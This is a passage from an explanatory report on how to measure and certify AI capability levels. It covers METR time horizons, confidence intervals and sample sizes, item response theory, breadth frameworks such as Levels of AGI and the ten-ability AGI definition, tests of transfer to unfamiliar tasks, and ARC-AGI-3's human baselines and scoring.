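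Extending the curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90% and 19 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is not reliable, because it depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape far from most of the data. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% an arbitrary and low bar that does not address reliability. It is arbitrary but practical, because a few faulty tasks disturb the middle of the curve less than its ends. Whether it is too low depends on how serious a failure would be. If a user can easily spot failures and try again, 50% seems adequate, because three independent attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

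Attempts at the same task are not independent. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, three attempts at a random task will produce at least one success only about 63% of the time, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

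The kind of task matters at least as much as the success rate. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on its software and research tasks. Work inside a company is also less tidy than METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures do not contradict a 27-hour horizon, because they come from different systems and methods than METR's, but they suggest that a level earned on tidy tasks should be reported with a description of those tasks.

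Estimates of time horizons are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours around Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours, so METR's data did not show that the model met an eight-hour threshold, even at a 50% success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A correction of that size could make a system lose its level even if its test results stayed the same.

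### How many tasks are enough

The firm that needs 90% of its letters right can treat a test as a sample of the letters it will send. If a system gets 92 out of 100, its true success rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A common way to show the range is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* independent trials, it runs between

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

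where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Shown to exceed 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 out of 100 | 92% | 85.0% to 95.9% | No |
| 920 out of 1,000 | 92% | 90.2% to 93.5% | Yes |

A published threshold of 90% should therefore specify whether the score or the bottom of the interval must reach 90%. Under the second rule, a system needs at least 96 out of 100 or 919 out of 1,000. If a level triggers safeguards against a dangerous ability, it makes more sense to use the top of the interval, so that a model does not avoid the safeguards just because the test was small.

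If a small test must prove that a system meets the required rate, many good systems will fail. A system with a true rate of 95% will get 96 or more out of 100 only about 44% of the time. With 1,000 letters, it will almost always pass, but a system with a true rate of 92% will still fail about four times in ten because it is so close to the required rate.

Scovel and Steinwart (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, suggest a way to decide how large a test needs to be. In their example, a customer asks for 95% confidence that a product will reach a performance of 1,000, then admits that 93% and 950 would also do. They argue that real requirements have some tolerance, which the test designer can use by setting one standard at which a product should normally pass and a lower one at which it should normally fail, and accepting either result in between.

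For the letters, the designer might want a system at 95% to pass at least nine times in ten and a system at 90% to pass at most once in twenty. That requires a test of about 250 letters. If the first system were at 92% instead, the test would need about 1,800. A ladder with many gates needs even larger tests, because each gate adds a chance of error.

Long tasks are expensive to time. *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Results based on few tasks are fragile, however. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. One extra success would therefore raise the success rate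 in that range by about 7 percentage points.

A perfect score needs its own calculation, because zero failures in a test does not mean a failure rate of zero. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time solves

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred perfect letters show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would then need about 4,700 letters to support the same claim.

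The rule also limits comparisons with people. If a system outscores everyone in a random sample of 100 people, the result shows only that it beats about 97% of the population sampled. Showing that it reaches the 99th percentile takes a sample of about 300, even if the system beats all of them.

### Difficulty and ability on one scale

Percentages are hard to compare when systems have taken different tests, since 70% on hard tasks may be more impressive than 90% on easy ones. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. Its simplest form is

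log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A system with an ability of 2 succeeds 88% of the time at difficulty 0 and 12% of the time at difficulty 4. The statistical software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of which systems solved which tasks.

A ladder could define a level as a fixed ability on this scale. Testers could then replace leaked tasks with new ones of known difficulty without moving the threshold, as long as enough systems had attempted both old and new tasks to put them on the same scale. The drawback is having to assume that one number describes a system's ability, so that two systems with the same number should do equally well on every task. This is false if one is good at databases and the other at graphics.

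The time horizon uses almost the same formula, with task length in place of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that substitution on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the relationship between length and difficulty to curve. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. On a ladder with levels at 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, the first step would therefore be much easier than the second, although both are tenfold increases.

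Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, so "80% success" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using item response theory, found that the 80% horizons under these two meanings differed by a factor of about ten for leading models. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes for an average task and under a minute for a random one, because very hard tasks lower the success rate on random tasks.

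The reanalysis originally claimed that METR used the more flattering meaning, based on a task of average difficulty. METR staff replied that their curve is fitted to every attempt at tasks of each length, which brings it closer to the random-task meaning, and the reanalysis's author withdrew the claim. A statistician who works with METR had also built a model of random-task success, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's, rather than a tenth. Because competent analysts disagree this much, 80% horizons from the existing data are a poor basis for a strict gate. A certificate that uses one should at least define it for a randomly chosen task, since that is what a buyer will face.

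### Repeated runs and related tasks

The Wilson interval and the rule of three both assume independent trials. AI tests often break that assumption because rerunning a system on the same task takes much less work than writing a new task. METR runs each system six times on every task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of these sets of six runs would be all successes or all failures if a system's chance of success depended only on the length of the task and each run were independent. The actual figure was 83%, so runs after the first one or two usually add little information.

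A standard formula shows how much the repeats are worth. If testers run each task *m* times, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task,

effective number of trials = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always solves a third, never solves a third and solves the other third half the time, which gives a *ρ* of two-thirds. Running a hundred such tasks six times each produces 600 results, but they carry only as much information as about 138 independent ones. Further runs of the same tasks could not raise that figure above 150. Repeated runs do show whether a system is consistent on a given task, which may be useful in itself.

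Related tasks cause the same problem. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a system that can do one task in a family is more likely to manage the others. METR allows for this by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as four tasks. In the extreme case where a system always passes or fails all the tasks in a family together, the set would contain only 79 independent tests. By the rule of three, a perfect score on all 228 would then show a failure rate below about 4%, compared with 1.3% if all the tasks were independent.

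The firm should therefore ask how many different tasks its laboratory used to get 920 out of 1,000. If the laboratory wrote 1,000 different letter-writing tasks, the system has met the 90% gate. If it wrote 100 and ran each one ten times, with runs as closely correlated as GPT-5's, the results give only as much information as about 143 independent trials. The confidence interval is then roughly 86% to 95%, so the test has not shown that the system meets the gate.

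## Measuring breadth across kinds of ability

A claim of general ability needs evidence of breadth, which is how many different kinds of ability a system shows at the required standard. A test that asks a system to write 1,000 different letters measures only how well it writes letters. Test designers can measure breadth by dividing tasks into families, setting a standard for each family and counting the families in which the system meets that standard.

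### How grouping changes the count

Tally got 94% on matching invoices, 91% on finding duplicates and 83% on letters. If the standard is 85%, it passes two families out of three. Someone who grouped the same 300 answers differently would get a different result:

| Families | Passed | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Matching; duplicates; letters | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Matching and duplicates together; letters | 1 of 2 | 50% |
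| Matching; duplicates and letters together (average 87%) | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Matching split into three file types, all passed; duplicates; letters | 4 of 5 | 80% |

None of these groupings is wrong in itself. A firm where one clerk does both the matching and the duplicate checks could reasonably treat them as one job. But designers should choose the families before they see any scores, or a developer can argue for whichever grouping makes its system look best.

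*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases half of its generality score on the average of four kinds of reasoning and half on sensory and motor ability, because of evidence that having a body is central to human thought. A model with full marks for reasoning and no body therefore scores 0.5, but it would score 0.8 if the five abilities counted equally.

### Levels of AGI and degrees of generality

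*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Its matrix has a row for each level of performance and two columns for breadth. The narrow column covers systems built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column covers those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

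| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
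| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues classed the best chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

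The Competent level is harder to reach than "50th percentile" suggests, because the system is compared on each task only with people who have the relevant skill. A system that matched the median translator, the median programmer and the median tax adviser would be only Competent at each, though hardly anyone could do all three jobs.

Nobody can yet award these levels strictly, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, whether any are required and how many a system must pass. They suggest that passing a majority would be enough for practical purposes, but also expect the share needed to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that performs at the Competent level on 70% of tasks would qualify under a majority rule but not under a 90% rule.

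Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying systems as simply narrow or general, because forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. Their scale runs from one task (G.1) through a set of closely related tasks (G.2), several domains that use different cognitive abilities (G.3), and the majority of human cognitive domains (G.4) to full generality (G.5). They put the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

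The scale distinguishes specialized systems better than the older matrix, which would put AlphaGo and Waymo's car in the same column. It is less useful for chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more capable than ChatGPT-3.5, but both get the same degree because the scale has no standard for how well a system must do in each domain. The degree also depends on what counts as a domain. Driving involves seeing, predicting what other drivers will do and planning a route. An assessor who treated these as separate domains could move Waymo's car to G.3. A ladder could combine the two proposals by using degrees for breadth and percentiles for the standard, but its designers would still have to publish a list of domains.

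### Ten equally weighted abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and lists ten abilities to test. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

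| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list of made-up words | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
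| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is odd in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading or reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

(The 58% that Fourati used for GPT-5 is a point higher than the figure here.)

The total averages the scores for each family rather than counting how many families a system passes. GPT-5 would pass three of the ten families if the passing standard were 90%, five if it were 60%, and eight if it were 40%. An average doesn't require choosing a standard, but a system that is mediocre at everything could also score 57%.

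Each family of abilities is worth at most ten points, so a model that proves new theorems scores no higher in mathematics than one that has just mastered the tested material. This makes sense for a measure of breadth, because an exceptional strength can't make up for more weakness in other families than an ordinary strength would.

Aguilera Briones points out that the ten families were in place before anyone scored a model, so a developer cannot pass by choosing a favorable subset. But the grouping affects the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) maps the ten families to an earlier list of 16 human abilities, which treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Merging those two families would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six physical or sensory abilities. Adding six such families would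 have lowered GPT-5's total to 36% if it had scored zero on all of them.

The weights within families matter too. Speed consists of ten skills worth one point each, so drawing circles quickly with a mouse counts as much as planning, for which the test's example is a two-week trip through three cities.

People grade the answers by hand, using task descriptions, examples and the best tests available at the time. Testers can therefore replace a leaked or saturated test without changing the definition. But two graders may disagree, as they may with levels described in prose.

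Newer models have no official scores. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which came out in November, took its scores from the same table. Epoch AI's general capability index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it merges many benchmarks into one number, so it cannot show whether the newer model is any better at storing memories. The 57% describes a 2025 model and is a poor guide to current ones.

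### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind uses a different set of ten families. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

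General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are not separate faculties here, although they supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points on the other list. Knowledge, for instance, falls under memory. Speed is not a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware, so Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately. The same model could look much broader on one list than on the other.

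Under the protocol, testers first run the system on varied, held-out tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults. Finally, they calculate what share of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten positions, one per faculty, with no overall score.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any of the ten faculties to struggle in at least some real situations, and a system above the median on all ten to do well in many. Most people would not meet the second standard. If scores on each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is realistic for human mental tests, only about one person in eleven would beat the median on all ten.

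No one has yet used the framework to publish a profile of a real system, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. One obstacle is a shortage of good tests. @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), a Japanese press article, describes a contest that Google DeepMind ran in March and April 2026 to find better tests for five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

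The two frameworks also disagree about tools. Suppose a chatbot cannot store new memories but saves notes to a file and reads them the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notes could earn it a good memory score. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and want to measure the missing ability itself. They argue, for example, that keeping everything in a model's working text takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

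Testing the whole system makes more sense for a buyer, provided the certificate lists the tools. The concern about longer jobs is a good reason to include them in the test. If the notes still work after a month, it matters little to the buyer that the model has no memory of its own.

### Weights and persistence

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes two objections to the ten-ability score. One is that it weights every ability equally, even though some deficits limit a system more than others. Slowness and an inability to retain anything new each lower the score by ten points, but a slow system can still learn and reason, given time, while a system that retains nothing new can never build on experience.

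Reynolds proposes weighting each ability by how central it is. The weights are based mostly on how closely each ability correlates with overall intelligence in people, and partly on judgments about which abilities depend on others. In an illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%; knowledge and mathematics get 13% each; working memory gets 12%; reading and writing together get 12%; vision and hearing get 8% each; memory storage and memory retrieval get 7% each; and speed gets 6%.

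These weights make the problem slightly worse. Storing memories, Reynolds's own example of an essential ability, counts for less than before, so a system that could not store memories but was perfect at everything else would score 93% instead of 90%. GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds also suggests treating a gap of more than ten points between the equal and unequal weightings as a warning of an uneven profile. GPT-5's gap is only about seven points, so it would not trigger the warning despite scoring zero for storage.

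Data on people cannot show how much a total lack of memory matters, because very few of the people tested lack memory entirely. Reynolds acknowledges that human correlations are a substitute for experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on others. Even with good weights, strengths could make up for a missing ability, and only a gate prevents this. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend reporting the whole profile because a total can hide a critical failure.

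The other objection is that a single test session cannot show whether an ability lasts. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning one day and 30% on similar problems the next. The example is odd, because a model with fixed parameters should reason about as well in a new session a week later. The objection is much stronger for learning, because learning requires retaining what was learned.

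To measure learning, Reynolds proposes teaching a system new material, testing it immediately, and testing it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The retention score is the average share of its original score that the system keeps. A system that scores 80% at first and then 60%, 50% and 40% keeps 75%, 62.5% and 50% of its original score, so its retention score is 62.5%. The test takes little enough effort to include in any ladder meant to measure learning.

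Reynolds has a similar index for whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a change in test conditions. If *r* is the average correlation between the original ten scores and the new ones, the index is

(1 + *r*) / 2.

A new profile unrelated to the old one therefore scores 0.5, so a pass mark would have to be well above that. The index also does not detect a drop that lowers every ability by the same proportion. A system whose ten scores all halved would still get a perfect 1, so Reynolds would report the change in the average alongside the index.

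Another proposal, which helps with the disagreement about tools, is to test the system with its usual supports, then with damaged ones, then with none. In Reynolds's invented example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, while another's falls only to 70% and then 65%. Reynolds would base the level on the results with weakened supports. That seems too strict for a product that always comes with its search tool, but a buyer could use the two later scores to judge what to expect when the tool fails.

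### Whether AI scores share a common factor

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single common factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. If AI systems had a strong factor like this, scores on a few tests might predict scores on the rest, so a breadth test could be short.

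Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. The study used 14 benchmarks, and 42% of the possible scores were available. Nineteen models had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. This is partly because later models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time.

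Krakauer also tested for change over time by comparing models from three periods on the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science. The common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onward. Krakauer interprets the decline as AI abilities beginning to diverge when developers introduced models specialized for reasoning.

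The evidence for this decline is weak. With only four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would typically produce a leading factor that accounts for about 60% of the variance. Saturation can also weaken correlations, because small differences near the maximum score are mostly noise. Krakauer says the last period has too few models for a statistical conclusion. Across all periods together, the factor still accounted for 93% of the variance on the same four benchmarks.

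A breadth test would still be necessary even with a strong common factor. The factor describes how models differ, so a weakness they all share has no effect on it. If every model scored zero for storing memories, the factor could still account for 90% of the variation on other tests. None of Krakauer's five core benchmarks tests hearing or remembering things between sessions.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) shows how a common factor and shared weaknesses can coexist. It estimates eight abilities for several systems. The systems had similar profiles but differed in overall level, with Google's two Gemini 3 models the strongest. Language, social understanding, and knowledge of facts and concepts were among the systems' strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight were among their weakest.

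Correlations may be more useful for deciding which tasks belong together. After Krakauer removed the common factor, competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and arithmetic word problems grouped with programming. Sorting tasks by subject would have put both kinds of mathematics together and hidden that difference. Nineteen models are too few to confirm these groupings, but designers with more data could use correlations to check their own.

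### What a level should say about an uneven system

Researchers say an AI system has a jagged profile when it is far better than people at some things and worse at others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts medical diagnosis and graduate-level science, where AI had overtaken its human comparison groups, with household work, where people were still far ahead of robots. Such profiles need dates because they can become outdated. The paper also cites a human advantage on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, but that result is from 2023 and systems have improved since then.

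Performance can also be uneven within a family. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. One system might score 90% on letters because it makes occasional mistakes on every kind, and another because it writes nine kinds perfectly and always fails at the tenth. The second system is better for a firm that knows which kind to give to a clerk, but it may be worse for a firm that doesn't, since every letter of that kind will be bad.

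A certificate should therefore list a system's weak areas as well as its level. Suppose a ladder set a standard of 40% for each of the ten abilities. GPT-5 would pass if the rule required meeting that standard on most abilities, but fail if it required all ten. A useful certificate would show that GPT-5 met the standard on eight abilities but scored 30% for speed and zero for storing memories. Morris and colleagues likewise want the documentation for leading models to describe their mix of performance levels.

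A system's strongest abilities matter too, especially when they are dangerous. Morris and colleagues warn about a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Under their "most tasks" rule, such a system could be rated an Emerging AGI overall while matching the top 1% of chemists. A regulator who saw only the overall rating would have no reason to examine the system's chemistry ability.

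## Measuring transfer to unfamiliar tasks

Transfer is success on kinds of task that the developer did not train or tune the system on. Testers have to measure it separately from breadth, because a developer can give a system great breadth by training it on one kind of task after another, and the system may still fail at the next kind.

Success on familiar tasks is weak evidence of transfer, even when every test item is new. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles whose hidden rule the solver infers from a few examples. No two puzzles are alike, so memorizing answers doesn't help. But a developer can have a model write similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. After millions of rounds, almost every test puzzle is close to one the model has already seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the tests, believes something like this has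 happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' color code correctly although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

Familiarity can also hurt performance. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on the wrong theory.

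### Grades of novelty

How much a success shows about transfer depends on what was new. The invoice system Tally could face at least four grades of novelty:

| What is new | Example for Tally |
|---|---|
| An item of a known kind | Another invoice in a familiar layout |
| A combination of known rules | An invoice with both a discount and a foreign currency, when training invoices had only one or the other |
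| A rule | A tax that no training invoice included |
| A domain | Checking insurance claims |

The grade depends on the training data as much as on the task. If Tally's developers had trained it on insurance claims, the last example would belong in the top row. Outsiders seldom know what data a commercial model was trained on, so they can rarely be sure which grade they are testing.

### An experiment with controlled novelty

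In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) avoided this problem by training their own small model, with about a million parameters, on puzzles they generated. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid with some numbers missing. As in Sudoku, every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once. The grid must also follow two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One rule might require each number in row 6 to be three higher than the number above it in row 1, with 1 following 6. Each set of rules makes up a "world", and they trained the model on 500 worlds.

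Three versions of the model were trained. One got a symbolic description of the extra rules, one got two solved puzzles from the same world, and one got no information about the rules. The last version serves as a baseline, because the numbers already in a grid give some clues to its rules. A puzzle counted as solved only if all 36 cells were right.

There are four levels of novelty. L0 is a new puzzle from a training world. L1 is a new set of rules, each of which the model has seen in other sets. L2 combines rules from two groups that never appeared together in training. L3 includes a new rule whose parts appeared in training. For example, the model may have seen rules that link two rows, and other rules about columns, and then be tested on a rule that links two columns.

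At L3, the result depends heavily on whether the model has seen the new rule's parts together. Training included links between some other columns in the "supported" case below, but no column links in the "unsupported" case.

| Level | No rule information | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: new puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| L1: new set of known rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
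| L2: new pairing of known rules | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| L3: new rule, supported | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| L3: new rule, unsupported | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

On unsupported new rules, the model with descriptions did worse than the model that had no information about them. The same thing happened in six further versions of the experiment, where it fell 9 to 17 points below the floor. Someone who tested only L0 and L1 would miss this and conclude that the model with descriptions had mastered the rules.

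Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a model that always receives the description comes to depend on it. Because the model never has to work out rules from the grid, they argue, it has no other way to solve the task when it cannot interpret the description. They tested this by hiding the description in half of the training examples. The score on unsupported rules rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, while the L1 score fell by about two points. This fits their explanation, though they did not examine the model's internal workings to confirm it.

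L1 scores did not show how well the description model handled the held-out column links. As the number of training worlds with column links rose from 0 to 228, the model's score on the held-out links rose from 34.6% to 79.0%, while its L1 score stayed at about 98%. A ladder that requires success on new rules therefore has to test new rules, and its designers should state which related rules the developer was allowed to train on.

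Even L3 is only mildly novel, since the new rule belongs to a familiar type. The experiment has no level for a completely new type of rule or a new domain. It also tests only one small puzzle-solving model, and large language models may behave differently.

### Unfamiliar scores relative to familiar ones

A simple measure of transfer is

transfer ratio = score on unfamiliar families / score on familiar families.

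If Tally gets 90% on familiar invoices and 63% on invoices from an unfamiliar industry, its ratio is 0.7. A system can have a high ratio even if it scores poorly on both kinds of task. In the puzzle experiment, with L1 as the familiar score and unsupported L3 as the unfamiliar one, the ratios are 0.35 for the model with descriptions, 0.66 for the one with examples and 0.69 for the one with no rule information. The model with no rule information therefore transfers best by this measure, though the model with examples scores higher on both kinds of puzzle. For this reason, a gate should set a threshold for the unfamiliar score itself, and the ratio can be listed beside that score on a certificate.

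Lower scores on unfamiliar tasks may also mean that those tasks are harder. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists a self-reported score of about 99.9% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results*, which leave out the public games, give the same model 35%. Poor transfer may explain only part of this gap, because the hidden games are harder for people too and the test settings may have differed. Testing people on both sets would separate the effect of difficulty from that of poor transfer. If people's scores fell by a fifth and the system's fell by two-thirds, difficulty alone would be a poor explanation.

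### Success after controlled changes

Testers can also keep the task and change its surroundings. They might rename the fields in Tally's accounting software, then move the buttons, then replace the screen, and record the system's success rate after each change. The results show how large a change the system can handle. However, this tests only a low grade of novelty, because the underlying job stays the same.

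*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* includes such a test in its score for tool use. The raw score is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of required kinds of tool that the system uses, its success rate after the changes, and a measure of how many kinds of tool there are. A system with full marks on the other two could fail half its tasks after the changes and still get 0.79, the cube root of 0.5. Chojecki recommends reporting results for several sizes of change, which would help a buyer more than the combined score.

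For robots, the surroundings can change from a simulator to the real world. The scale measures this with

agreement = 1 − |success rate in simulation − success rate in reality|.

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality scores 1 − |0.95 − 0.80| = 0.85. A robot that always fails in both gets a perfect score of 1. So does a robot that succeeds at one half of its tasks in simulation and only the other half in reality, because its two success rates are equal even though the results disagree on every task.

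Chojecki partly corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the agreement term, the real success rate and a safety score, so the robot that always fails gets zero overall. But a developer can still raise a robot's score by making it worse in simulation. With a perfect safety score, the robot that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality gets 0.88 overall. If the developer lowers its success in simulation to 80%, it gets 0.93, although it is no better in reality. The agreement term is useful for deciding whether to trust a simulator, but the real success rate is a better measure of whether a skill transfers.

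### The amount of experience needed

Two systems may end up equally good at a new task after very different amounts of practice. Suppose Tally needs five corrected invoices from a new supplier to reach 90% accuracy, and a rival needs 200. For a firm that gets ten invoices a year from each supplier, only Tally would be useful. Testers can measure practice in examples, attempts, moves or hours, provided they fix the standard the system has to reach.

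Low scores on such tests need checking, because a system may have failed for a reason other than slow learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which measures how systems acquire skills over a long stream of new rules and games, reports a trial of the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 100 puzzles. On 61 of them, the model reached its reply length limit before giving an answer, so its score is weak evidence of what it can learn.

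### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test that measures how much experience a system needs. It has 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", so the player has to try things, watch what changes and work out what counts as winning.

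The designers tried to remove every advantage from knowledge. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. They are also turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

Each game has several levels. *Schema* (2026) notes that the first is an easy introduction and that later levels combine what the player has already learned. The test therefore covers two grades of novelty, with new rules in each game and new combinations of those rules in its later levels.

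To check that games differ enough, the designers compared the lengths of programs that solve them. Two games are probably too similar if one program that solves both is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions have 400 and 600 lines, the threshold is 500 lines.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco (486 according to the technical paper, 458 according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). Participants attended 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game, with no practice. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level.

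*VISTA* (2026) compares several tests that use games. One of them, GameWorld, reports results for only two people, both graduate students in computer science.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median in April 2026 after finding that one lucky early choice could decide the baseline.

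ARC Prize's claim that humans score 100% means that at least two people solved each game, not that most people solved most games. On the public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, 12 of the 14 players failed. In a forum post, momom2 complains that the scoring guarantees a high human score, because people who fail don't affect the baseline. The rule for keeping games also lets in some that few people can solve. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is still about a 26% chance that two or more of ten testers will.

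The criticism of the slogan is right, but the scoring makes the test more demanding for AI. A system that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player on every level of every game, and the average participant fell far short of that.

### How the score works

If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, then

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

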